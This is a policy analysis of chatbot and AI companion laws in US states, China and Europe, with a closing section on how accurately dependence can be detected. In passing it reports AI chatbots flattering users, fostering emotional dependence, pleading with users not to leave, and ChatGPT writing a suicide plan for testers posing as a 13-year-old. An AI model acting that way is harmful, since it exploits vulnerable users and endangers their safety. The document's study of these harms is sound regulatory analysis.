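New York's definition is unusually broad, and companies had spent much of the year trying to narrow definitions. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but added provisions that favoured AI companies. Five exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have spared Meta and Google. The bills also limited who could sue, and applied the rules for children only where a company was fairly certain that a user was a minor.

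Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about Google's role. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said lobbyists supply full bill texts and then use other groups to create an appearance of local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The bills' similar wording suggests coordination but does not show who wrote the exemptions.

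The companies have some legitimate reasons for wanting narrower laws. Without an exemption for embedded chatbots, the help function in a spreadsheet might need a suicide protocol. Bagchi also argued that making companies responsible for recognising minors could force them to verify ages or collect more user data. During the earlier fight over AB 1064, the Chamber's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, wrote of the bill's definition of AI companions that "You'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit", according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. He feared that the bill would discourage educational tools for children.

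An exemption for embedded chatbots can still be much wider than it looks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* would exclude "a feature within another software application" that is "not designed to simulate emotional companionship", with an exception for social media. It is unclear whether the feature or the surrounding application must lack that design. If it is the application, an assistant inside an email program, where A's nightly conversations could begin, would be exempt even if it behaved like a devoted friend, because email programs are not designed for companionship.

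The word "primarily" can also have opposite effects depending on where legislators put it. New York's 2025 law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for certain kinds of work, which helps a company that advertises its assistant as a productivity tool. Governor Polis signed Colorado's final law on 29 May, according to Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026). It covers publicly accessible AI that "primarily simulates human conversation" (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). Here "primarily" describes how people interact with the product, so an assistant that does everything through conversation is probably covered however it is advertised.

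Washington took a third approach. Its definition resembles California's, according to Mayer Brown's law firm note *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) reports that the definition excludes systems used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. That condition is much harder for ChatGPT to meet than one covering systems used "primarily" for such purposes.

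| Law | Deciding words | Likely result for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help | Arguably outside |
| New York S9051B | Excludes such tools only if they are "unable to respond" on other topics | Covered |
| Colorado HB26-1263 | Covers public systems that "primarily" simulate human conversation | Probably covered |
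| Washington HB 2225 | Excludes systems used only for productivity and similar purposes | Probably covered if it can sustain a human-like relationship |

### Twelve states and several definitions

By July 2026, twelve states had passed some form of consumer chatbot law, most recently Hawaii, according to LaCasse. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, and Arizona's governor vetoed one.

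The laws differ most in scope. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) puts Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the broadest group, whose laws cover publicly accessible AI that mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not it is designed to sustain relationships. The other eight used narrower tests. S9051B has since given New York a definition at least as broad as those of the four states, but only for its restrictions on minors' chatbots.

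MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that most state companion chatbot laws exempt systems whose "primary purpose is not companionship". Some exemptions are narrower than that summary suggests, since California and Washington exempt tools used *only* for listed purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum found that many bills do not specify how to treat a chatbot that does several jobs, as general-purpose assistants normally do.

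Some bills use a different test. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026), proposals in Pennsylvania and Louisiana on mental health chatbots would apply where a system both simulates a therapist's conversation and leads the user to reasonably believe it is providing treatment. A provider could not escape such a rule by calling its product a wellbeing app if users reasonably understood it as therapy. But the rule might not cover chatbots that people rely on as friends, since those users don't necessarily think they are being treated.

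These distinctions matter less in court when states sue under general consumer protection law, which does not require them to show that a chatbot is a "companion". Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under that law in October, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

### Federal bills and pre-emption

A single federal definition would replace the varied state definitions if Congress also overrode state laws. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would define companions as chatbots that a company designs or markets to simulate companionship or emotional relationships, according to *The Chatbot Moment*. House members added the SAFE Bots Act, which has rules for chatbots that talk to minors, to a broader children's bill called the KIDS Act (unrelated to the EU proposal). Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026.

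A definition based on design or marketing would have the same problem as one based on intended purpose: it could exclude general-purpose assistants, because companies do not sell them mainly as friends. If Congress adopted such a definition and barred states from going further, New York could lose the power to restrict how ChatGPT talks to teenagers. New York's rules could stay if federal law set only a minimum.

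Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes federal rules that include guidelines for how chatbots interact with minors, notices that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, and a procedure for pausing conversations about self-harm and directing users to help. The proposal's effect on reliance on chatbots would depend mostly on the guidelines for minors. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media thinks Congress is unlikely to pass strong legislation and told Axios' *AI+ Government* that overriding state laws with a weak federal law is "a nonstarter". President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but his warning does not repeal their existing laws.

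### Free speech and age checks

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says S9051B is so vague that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also fears that companies will restrict tutoring and coding tools for minors. In its memo on the earlier draft, the Business Council predicted that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools.

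The constitutional objection is strongest against the rule on opinions. A law that forbids a chatbot to present a view of a novel as its own restricts expression fairly directly, even if its purpose is to prevent a false impression of friendship. Defenders can reply that the statute regulates "design features" of a product sold to children, as a state might regulate a toy. That reply is harder to make because the sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, praised the bill for putting guardrails on "how chatbots talk to children", as LaCasse quotes her. A court might strike down one restriction and keep the rest, because the statute has a clause preserving the remaining provisions in that case. The memory rule would probably be easier to defend than the rule on opinions because it concerns what data a chatbot may use.

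No court appears to have ruled on S9051B yet. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat chatbot output as protected speech at that early stage of the case. The ruling helps New York a little, but it left the question open and does not bind judges there.

A separate objection is that every adult who wants the full version of an assistant must submit to an age check. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. New York can cite that ruling, but it concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors. Most of what an assistant says, including much of what S9051B restricts, would be lawful for a person to say to a child. New York's requirements to delete the data and offer an alternative to government identification partly address privacy concerns,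 but an adult who objects to any check can use only the restricted version.

### A, B and C in New York

The 2025 law may not cover A's assistant, and A would learn nothing new from its notices anyway. From January, S9051B will protect A until A passes an age check, which would give A a less restricted assistant. Unlike the EU's KIDS Act, S9051B would let the assistant retain information about A's work before then, because its memory rule covers only health, wellbeing and personal matters. A could therefore keep the restricted version without much inconvenience at the office. The assistant could still respond when A complained about a colleague, but it could not ask about the colleague the next evening.

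New York protects B, the 16-year-old, more strongly than California, where an assistant may apparently remember older teenagers' conversations by default. In New York, the assistant may not use what B confided in earlier conversations, and neither B nor a parent can turn that rule off. It also may not flatter B, claim to be a friend, or ask unprompted how B is feeling. B can still confide in it every night for as long as B likes, but will have to explain the situation again each time.

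C's companion falls under the 2025 law if it remembers C, asks about C's feelings unprompted and keeps up a personal dialogue, as most companions presumably do. The small firm must then give C the notices and maintain a suicide protocol. It must also check C's age under S9051B, because the rules for minors would forbid the relationship C is paying for. Once the firm has confirmed that C is an adult, New York has no specific rule against the companion telling C it would be heartbroken if C left.

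## China's rules on human-like AI interaction

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services cover services that simulate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. A work assistant is exempt only if it involves no continuing emotional interaction, so it is debatable whether the measures cover a general-purpose assistant such as ByteDance's Doubao. Providers must respond when a user shows signs of dependence. The measures protect adults as well as minors, whereas New York's strictest chatbot rules stop applying once a user is found to be an adult.

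### China's earlier AI rules

China has regulated AI one technology or type of service at a time. Rules on recommendation algorithms came first, in March 2022. They apply to news feeds, short videos, search rankings and online shopping, and require services to let users turn off personalised recommendations, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules. Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023 and cover software-generated text, voices, images and virtual characters. Since August 2023, a third set has covered generative AI services offered to the public.

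None of these rules depends on how a user relates to a system. All three still apply alongside the Interim Measures, so a companion provider must also register its algorithm, label AI-generated content and verify users' identities, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains.

The 2023 rules on generative AI mentioned addiction, but *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) calls that provision vague and says that no enforcement followed. China already limited the time minors could spend on video games, and the new Measures are its first serious attempt to treat AI the same way.

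According to the Beijing News report *告别“赛博恋人”？* (程, 2026), a CAC official said that human-like services showed great potential in childcare and company for older people, but could harm minors, threaten lives and make ethical problems worse. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. These answers, like those in the ChatGPT trial, record what respondents preferred, not whether they had lost friends.

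### What changed between the draft and the final text

The draft that the CAC published for comment in December 2025 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) was broader in scope than the final text and in some ways more intrusive. The law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 (2026) provides a full Japanese translation of the final text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Simulates human personality and interacts emotionally | Simulates human personality and provides *continuing* emotional interaction |
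| Exclusions | None | Customer service, knowledge Q&A, work assistants, education, research and similar services, if they involve no continuing emotional interaction |
| Dependence | Provider must assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | Provider must be able to warn of over-dependence and must act on signs it discovers |
| Users who speak of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | Provider intervenes, for example by offering help |
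| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Older users | No simulation of their relatives | Safety warnings and guidance on healthy use |
| Fines | None in the draft itself | RMB 10,000 to 200,000 |

Singer and Sheehan pointed out in February that the draft's definition could cover nearly every public chatbot, since most can interact emotionally when prompted. They doubted the CAC wanted this, because strict duties on all chatbots would hurt Chinese companies competing with American ones. The word "continuing" and the exclusions largely address that concern.

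Dropping the human takeover was probably wise. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly joined a conversation the user thought was private. The CAC also relaxed the draft's requirement that providers get separate consent to train models on any of a user's conversations. The final text requires it only for sensitive personal information in them.

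### Is Doubao covered when people confide in it?

The Measures do not mention intended purpose. Their list of excluded services reads like a list of purposes, but these services are excluded only if they do not provide continuing emotional interaction. Some summaries leave this condition out. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, for example, lists work assistants among the exempted technologies without it. A company that relied on this summary might wrongly think it could avoid the rules by calling its chatbot a work assistant.

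The definition includes emotional care, companionship and support by text, voice or video, which supports covering Doubao when a user confides in it every night. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) use continuity to distinguish long-term companionship from a one-off customer service chat. By that test, four months of nightly conversations look much more like companionship.

ByteDance could reply that it provides a general tool that some people happen to use for comfort, and that a neutral assistant does not simulate a person the way a chatbot with a name, a history and a cloned voice does. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes the rules as applying to services "designed to foster emotional connection", which would help ByteDance. But the text of the rules is not limited to services designed for that purpose.

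Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, takes a middle position in *拟人化互动服务之变*, a Southern Metropolis Daily report (冯, 2026). In Zhang's view, the rules never covered tools for looking things up or writing documents, but a tool would break them if its provider secretly gave it "emotional memory" and its conversations turned into companionship. A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify, because its memory is not secret and has ordinary uses.

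The text also does not say when emotional interaction becomes "continuing", though one complaint about a colleague is clearly not enough and a hundred nights of confidences clearly are. The term is especially hard to apply at launch, when the provider is supposed to assess the service, because no one can yet know which users will come back for comfort.

A technical standard could settle some of this. Singer and Sheehan report that the CAC's standards committee had begun work on one by February. They also report that committee member Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar, had proposed counting a conversation as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system recognises the user's emotions, the result affects its replies, and the system shows a "structured empathetic style".

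Doubao would probably meet Hong's test whenever it noticed that a user was miserable and replied gently, whereas the EU's rules on emotion recognition do not cover typed words. But Hong's test does not specify how long emotional interaction must continue, and the final text of the Measures requires the interaction to be continuous as well as emotional. When the Measures took effect, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that supporting standards still had to be developed, according to 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*.

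The text therefore probably covers Doubao for its most attached users, though nobody has settled the point.

### Scope, safety assessments and the user's condition

The Measures combine three kinds of trigger. The first is interaction-based and determines which services they cover. Whatever its size, a covered provider may not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of its service. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop at once and may not prolong the conversation to keep them.

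A covered provider also may not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. This rule describes the harm identified by Shi and colleagues more directly than any of the European or American laws already in force do. However, it seems to require all these elements together, so an authority might have to show that a chatbot flattered someone, made them dependent and damaged their friendships. That would be difficult if the chatbot was merely patient and kind.

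The second layer is a safety assessment, which the provider submits to the provincial internet regulator. A provider must carry one out when it launches a human-like service, adds such features to an existing product or significantly changes the service through new technology. It must also do so when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, far below the EU's threshold of 45 million. Because a launch already requires an assessment, the user thresholds mainly ensure that a growing service is assessed again.

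App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment, so a small firm cannot easily skip it. The assessment covers users' ages, how long they use the service and how the provider identifies people in extreme distress. This information would help a regulator find heavy use, but the assessment does not specifically require a count of users who have become dependent.

The third layer depends on the condition of an individual user:

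- If a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help.
- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must remind them prominently, for instance in a pop-up, that an AI produced the content.
- After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user to watch the time.
- If a user faces a major financial loss or a clear threat to life, such as a suicide attempt, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

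Under the text of the rules, the two-hour reminder applies to every user, although Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone both link it to signs of dependence. Like California's three-hour reminder, it would rarely affect someone who has a short conversation every night.

The duty to act on signs of dependence could apply to that person, and no European or American law already in force requires this for an adult. To comply, a provider must be able to recognise dependence, which is a serious problem in its own right. The required response is also weak. 段 and colleagues expect people to be much less likely to become dependent when they know they are talking to a machine, but several users told China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊, *“擦边”，一夜终结*, 2026) that they had always known this, and some of them were deeply attached anyway.

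### Virtual partners, emergency contacts and fines

A provider may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or a similar intimate relationship, even with a parent's permission. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must take effective measures to identify minors, and must then switch them to a "minor mode" or do whatever else national rules require. The mode must offer time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

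The ban is easy to apply to a character sold as a boyfriend or a mother. It is less clear whether "similar" relationships include one with a best friend, or one with an assistant that never names the relationship.

The emergency contact rule also applies to adults. The draft required contact details only from minors and older people, but under the final text, providers must ask every user for necessary information such as age and a guardian or emergency contact. Calling a relative could save a user's life, but it could also endanger a user who is afraid of that relative, and the text makes no exception for this.

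The fines are small. If no other law provides a penalty, authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and require the provider to suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they must order it to stop the service and may fine it RMB 10,000 to 100,000. The fine rises to RMB 100,000 to 200,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. The maximum is about $30,000, roughly a fifth of the price of the most expensive companion robot that the Chinese company UBTech launched in June.

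The fine would hardly matter to ByteDance or the e-commerce company Alibaba, but an order to close a popular service would. Other laws can also impose much harsher penalties. China News Weekly describes a case in which a court held the main developers of the app Alien Chat criminally liable after finding that they had instructed its model to allow explicit sexual content.

### What happened when the rules took effect

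Several of the largest companies responded by removing their "agents", which here included chatbot characters with their own personality and sometimes a cloned voice. Tencent's Yuanbao removed its agents on 30 June, and Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen ended theirs on 15 July. Doubao gave "product function adjustment" as its reason.

In 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, links the removals to the agents' long-term memory and fixed personas, because these can produce continuing emotional interaction. Zhang Linghan adds that the platforms had too many user-made agents to check each one, so closing the feature was the safe choice.

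ByteDance stayed in the companion business. Doubao's notice told users they could create new agents in Maoxiang, another ByteDance app. According to 程, the economist Zhu Keli expects general-purpose apps to keep companionship in separate products with their own review systems and protections for minors.

This separation reintroduces something like intended purpose, because the company decides which app is a tool and which is a companion, and regulators may come to treat each app accordingly. It also does not help people who confide in the ordinary assistant without creating a character. People already attached to a character now have a reason to move to an app devoted to such characters.

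Many users were distressed at losing their AI companions. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, aged 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Another user had created an AI character based on a boyfriend who died in a traffic accident in June. Four days after finishing it, the user learned it would disappear and told China News Weekly it felt like losing him again.

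These accounts show that some users had come to rely on their companions, and that a rule against dependence can hurt people who are already dependent. The Measures require a provider to announce a closure in advance if it can, but not to phase a companion out or offer users support. Doubao let users save their conversations until 15 October, while Qwen said its users would lose access to theirs when the service closed.

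Regulators have concentrated on sexual content. Before July, officials in Hangzhou had the companion app EchoMe taken down after Southern Metropolis Daily reported on its sexually suggestive characters and a youth mode that users could skip. On 20 July, the CAC announced a campaign against several online problems, including AI characters that produce vulgar or suggestive content. Tian Feng, who heads a research institute, told 冯 that Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 agents that broke the rules.

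Some apps added identity checks or suspended their service, but compliance was uneven. After 15 July, the newspaper's reporters still found sexualised characters on one app, including some described as 16-year-old girls. Sexualised characters were a sensible place for officials to start because reviewers can recognise them easily, but starting there does not yet show how officials will deal with a polite chatbot that a user has become dependent on.

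### Privacy, content control and vague terms

The Measures protect privacy by requiring providers to encrypt conversations and control access to them, let users copy or delete their chat histories, and get consent before sharing conversations with others unless the law provides otherwise. But providers must also watch for signs of distress, financial danger and dependence, which requires software to examine what people say in private. The final text no longer requires providers to assess every user's level of dependence, though they would probably have to do something similar to detect the signs.

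The rules on content go well beyond psychological safety. A companion may not generate material that endangers national security, promotes "historical nihilism" (officially, accounts of history that the Communist Party rejects) or goes against "core socialist values". The developer's training data must also conform to those values. Someone who confides a political grievance may therefore get a guarded reply from a service that can identify them. A country could adopt the duties on emotional dependence without either restriction.

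The official reasons for the rules concern safety and health, but some users suspect another motive. ABC News quotes a 22-year-old designer who, like many others, thinks the government wants women to have children instead of AI boyfriends. The article offers no direct evidence of this.

Vague terms are a more practical problem. Zhang Linghan thinks the hardest part of applying the Measures is the lack of a numerical standard for when a chatbot is inducing addiction or a user needs human help. Liu Wei, who runs a human-computer interaction laboratory in Beijing, says in China News Weekly that ordinary comfort is hard to distinguish from encouraging users to depend on the chatbot, especially when a check covers only a single moment.

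Liu suggests looking for specific signs, such as a chatbot that disparages the user's real relationships or claims an exclusive bond. A list of such signs, like California's, would be easier to enforce than a general ban on "excessive" catering.

董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also think the Measures do not clearly identify who is responsible, and would separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. They want regulators to consider mental state when deciding who is vulnerable. That would matter for lonely adults, who get none of the extra protection that the Measures give to minors and older people.

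Li Di, founder of the AI company Nextie, defended the vagueness, telling China News Weekly that overcorrecting at first and then settling on reasonable limits could help the industry agree on how to behave. That may be true for companies, but the process is harder on users who lost a companion during the overcorrection. Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should also find ways to support people who seek comfort from AI. The designer quoted by ABC News, for example, turned to a chatbot after moving to Chengdu for a first job and not knowing anyone there of the same age.

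### A, B and C as users in China

The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. According to Latham & Watkins, they probably do not apply to providers based abroad, so suppose that A and B use Doubao and C uses an AI companion from a small Chinese firm.

A, the adult who began with work email, has a good argument that the Measures cover Doubao, because its conversations with A have become continuing emotional support. If regulators agree, ByteDance must not induce A to depend on the assistant. If it discovers that A does depend on it, it must remind A that the assistant is an AI, which A already knows. If regulators treat Doubao's main chat as a work tool, the Measures do not protect A. Removing the agents did not affect A, who never created one.

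B, at 16, is too old to need a parent's consent but is not allowed to have a virtual partner or relative. An assistant that helps with homework and listens to B's troubles is neither, so the ban probably does not affect it. If the Measures cover Doubao, B should be in minor mode, and B's parents could set time limits and see roughly how B uses it. They might notice the nightly conversations before anyone else. B might also stop confiding in the assistant because B's parents can see this, and have no one else to turn to.

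The rules clearly cover C's companion, and the firm must complete a safety assessment however few users it has. As an adult, C may still have a virtual partner. But if the partner kept telling C that nobody else understood C as well, and C lost touch with friends as a result, the firm could be breaking a specific rule, unlike in New York or California. The firm must also let C end a conversation without the partner pleading with C to stay, and contact someone C has named if C's life is in danger. If the firm decides that compliance costs too much, it can close the service after giving notice.

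## Proposals to regulate by observed use, design or duty of care

China already requires companies to act when they discover that a user depends too heavily on a human-like chatbot. Researchers and campaigners in Europe and the United States have proposed other ways to regulate chatbots by how people use them, ranging from a short notice in the chat to treating some chatbots as medical devices. Any duty that depends on a user's emotional state requires detecting that state, and detection is much less reliable than a high accuracy figure suggests.

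### Notices, memory limits and audits

Shi and colleagues want laws like California's SB 243 to clearly cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Providers would have to tell new users that conversations may turn to emotional support and may weaken their preference for human support. Users would see another notice when a chat moved from a task to emotional support. These laws would also limit what an assistant carries over from one emotional conversation to the next.

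The other proposals concern the company more than the individual user. Providers could no longer tie emotional support to engagement metrics such as time spent or return visits, and their chatbots would sometimes encourage people to share a problem with a friend. Major platforms would also have to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with loneliness or less human contact. These audits could reveal a worrying pattern, but not whether the chatbot caused it.

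### A duty of care and safety ratings

Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, proposes a duty of care for systems that people use in emotionally sensitive contexts. The test would be "observable use patterns rather than product marketing". A provider with this duty would have to:

- involve clinicians in design, monitor outcomes and direct users to professional care when appropriate
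- stop its chatbot from making people feel guilty for leaving or claiming to be in love with them
- let users take their data elsewhere, and plan for the day a companion closes

To avoid these duties, a provider would have to actively discourage health-related use. The paper does not specify how much emotional use would trigger them, which matters a great deal for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users.

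Goutbeek would also ban advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. OpenAI would then have to choose between adverts and a ChatGPT that responds with empathy. If legislators found that too strict, they could at least ban paid influence inside chatbots' replies, a practice no major provider used when the paper appeared in April 2026.

The paper proposes an independent rating body modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings. Euro NCAP can't ban a car, but after the Rover 100 received one star in 1997, demand collapsed and Rover stopped making it. A similar body could test whether a chatbot pleads with users to stay, or whether its safeguards weaken over a long session. Goutbeek cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds and ChatGPT wrote a suicide plan after 65 minutes,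 which a shorter test could have missed.

Five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars, so buyers can put some trust in car safety ratings. But nobody has yet shown that chatbots with good test results leave fewer people dependent. Chatbot ratings would therefore initially measure conduct, which is useful, rather than risk.

### Psychological harm in the AI Act

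SciencesPo's law clinic, DIGILAW Clinique, and the European consumer organisation BEUC together propose amending the AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation so that psychological harm counts even without physical injury or material damage. Regulators could use World Health Organization definitions to decide what qualifies. More immersive AI companions would face stricter compliance standards, and companies would have to report large-scale psychological harm.

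The amendment would help a person whose chatbot manipulated them into severe anxiety, but probably not someone who grew dependent on a kind and honest assistant.

### Classifying a chatbot by what it does

Gennari and Palmieri (2026), in *AI Companions for Mental Health*, argue that regulators should classify a chatbot partly by its function in practice. They would presume that health-related rules apply, including medical device rules where appropriate, when several of these signs are present:

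1. The chatbot gives tailored guidance or reassurance about distress, trauma or self-harm.
2. It holds long conversations that resemble counselling.
3. It adapts to earlier conversations or to what it infers about the user's state of mind.
4. People will foreseeably use it in place of professional care, or alongside it.
5. Vulnerable people use it or are likely to.

This would stop companies from avoiding medical device rules by calling their products wellbeing apps. But ChatGPT arguably shows all five signs, and it would be odd to require clinical trials of a product that people mostly use to write emails and code. Gennari and Palmieri accept that some AI companions should stay outside medical device law. They would also keep intended use as one factor among several, because they concede that it gives companies legal certainty.

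Proponents of the test hope the EU's Court of Justice will adopt it by interpreting existing law. The court's July 2026 ruling on hospital wristbands makes that less likely if the law firm Osborne Clarke is right that a maker's statements must still point to a medical purpose.

Regulators could apply this test without identifying any individual dependent user, because its five signs describe a product and the people who generally use it. Safety ratings don't require identifying dependent users either, but a notice shown during a chat depends on software correctly assessing that particular conversation.

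### How many alerts would be right?

Suppose a provider has a detector that correctly classifies 95% of emotional conversations and 95% of all others. The 95% figure is an illustrative assumption, and real accuracy is probably lower.

Shi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of conversations are emotional. At that rate, 300 of 10,000 conversations would be emotional. The detector would correctly flag 285 of them and wrongly flag 485, or 5%, of the other 9,700. Only 285 of the 770 alerts, or 37%, would be correct.

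Dependent users are much rarer. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", according to Platformer. Attachment is not dependence, but suppose that 0.15% of users are dependent and that the detector is as accurate for people as for conversations.

| | Emotional conversations | Dependent users |
|---|---|---|
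| Assumed share | 3% | 0.15% |
| Number checked | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Real cases | 300 | 1,500 |
| Correct alerts | 285 | 1,425 |
| False alerts | 485 | 49,925 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 37% | 2.8% |

The general formula is:

share of correct alerts = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of real cases, s is the share of real cases the detector catches, and f is the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. For half the alerts about dependence to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 700 non-dependent users, instead of one in 20.

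ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimate. A detector with 95% accuracy would have wrongly flagged about 40 million of them.

The 0.15% figure is uncertain for the same reason. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect and measure, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. If its method wrongly counted one ordinary user in 1,000, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the users counted.

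### From a gentle notice to a phone call

Whether 37% is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. If the provider shows a line of text saying that the chat has turned to emotional support, a false alarm irritates the user for a moment. People would learn to ignore the notice if there were too many false alarms, but the duty is still defensible at this level of accuracy.

It is less clear that a notice would do much good. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged flattery, human-like claims and other problems as they chatted. After two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of the risks, but their behaviour did not necessarily change in ways the researchers could observe. One participant did report putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how often the chatbot flattered. The tool flagged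 problems in single exchanges, not a drift from tasks into emotional support, so the study is only indirect evidence about the notice Shi and colleagues want.

A cap on memory does more harm when the detector is wrong. An assistant might forget the details of a work project because the user sounded upset while describing it. That is annoying but reversible, particularly if the user can correct the mistake.

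If only 2.8% of users flagged for suspected dependence were actually dependent, contacting their relatives would be indefensible. The provider would contact a relative wrongly about 35 times for every correct contact, and each contact would reveal something about a person's private conversations. China's rules sensibly reserve such contact for threats to life and major financial losses.

Suicide risk justifies acting on weaker evidence, because a missed case can end in death. But OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who express suicidal intent in a given week is also 0.15%, so a detector with 95% accuracy would be wrong just as often. People who state their intent are probably easier to identify than people who are slowly becoming dependent. Even so, a provider should show the user a crisis line at once and have a trained person check the conversation before anyone phones the family.

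Repeated checks can help with problems that develop slowly. If a provider acted only after three separate alerts, and the detector's mistakes were independent of each other, about 91% of the users it acted on would be dependent, and it would still catch 86% of dependent users. The real improvement would be smaller because the mistakes would not be independent. Someone who jokingly calls an assistant "my love" may do so every week. *From Reliance to Overreliance* similarly recommends graduated responses to recurring patterns instead of reactions to isolated remarks.

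### What current detectors can do

*From Reliance to Overreliance* also provides the most relevant test of real detectors. It used three openly available language models to look for 14 behaviours linked to overreliance in the donated Replika and Character.AI chats. For 12 of the behaviours, at least one version of the detector met the paper's standard, which included an F1 score of at least 0.70. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of real cases found, and 1 is a perfect score.

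The two failures matter more than the twelve successes because they involve some of the behaviours closest to the harm that worries legislators. No version detected users saying that they had no need to talk to other people, or returning to the chatbot compulsively. These behaviours were also the rarest in the data, with five examples of the first and one of the second, so this was a weak test of the detectors.

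The scores also came from an artificial mix in which one message in five showed the behaviour. In the full set of conversations, 178 of 12,726 user messages, or 1.4%, showed emotional dependence on the AI. The best detector for that behaviour had an F1 score of 0.784. If, in the test, it found 78.4% of real cases and 78.4% of its alerts were correct, it wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the other messages. With the same error rates and the natural rate of 1.4%, only about 17% of its alerts would be correct. That estimate may be too low, because the researchers made half of the negative examples deliberately difficult.

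The trained human annotators' first labels matched only about 74% of the time for a typical overreliance behaviour, so no detector can reliably reach 95% accuracy on these questions.

Part of the difficulty is that dependence shows mainly in a person's life outside their chatbot use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, gives criteria under which long conversations, affectionate language and even a preference for AI do not count as dependence if the person still functions independently and has other support. A chat log may contain no evidence of either. By these criteria, the shift in preferences that Shi and colleagues measured would not count as dependence.

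Asking people directly avoids some of this. Questionnaires on AI dependence include statements such as "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found emotional effects even though very few participants used chatbots for companionship. But someone who is dependent may not realise it or want to admit it, and a provider could not realistically make every user fill in a questionnaire each month.

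### Does detection mean reading private conversations?

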